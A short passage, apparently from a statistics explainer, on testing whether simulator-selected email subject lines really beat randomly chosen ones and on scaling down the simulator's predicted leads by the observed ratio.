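2. For each email, also pick one generated line at random.
3. Send the winner and the random line to randomly chosen groups of customers, and compare their average open rates across emails.
4. Divide the winners' real lead by the lead that the simulator predicted.

In the normal model with r = 0.5, a test that sends each of 15 winners and 15 random lines to 500 recipients (15,000 emails in total) has about a 90% chance of showing that selection helps. If the winners lead by three points when the simulator predicted six, the shop should halve the leads it predicts for future winners. This correction applies only to the N the shop tested.

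If the shop uses these results to retrain or adjust the simulator, it needs new winners to find out whether the simulator has improved.
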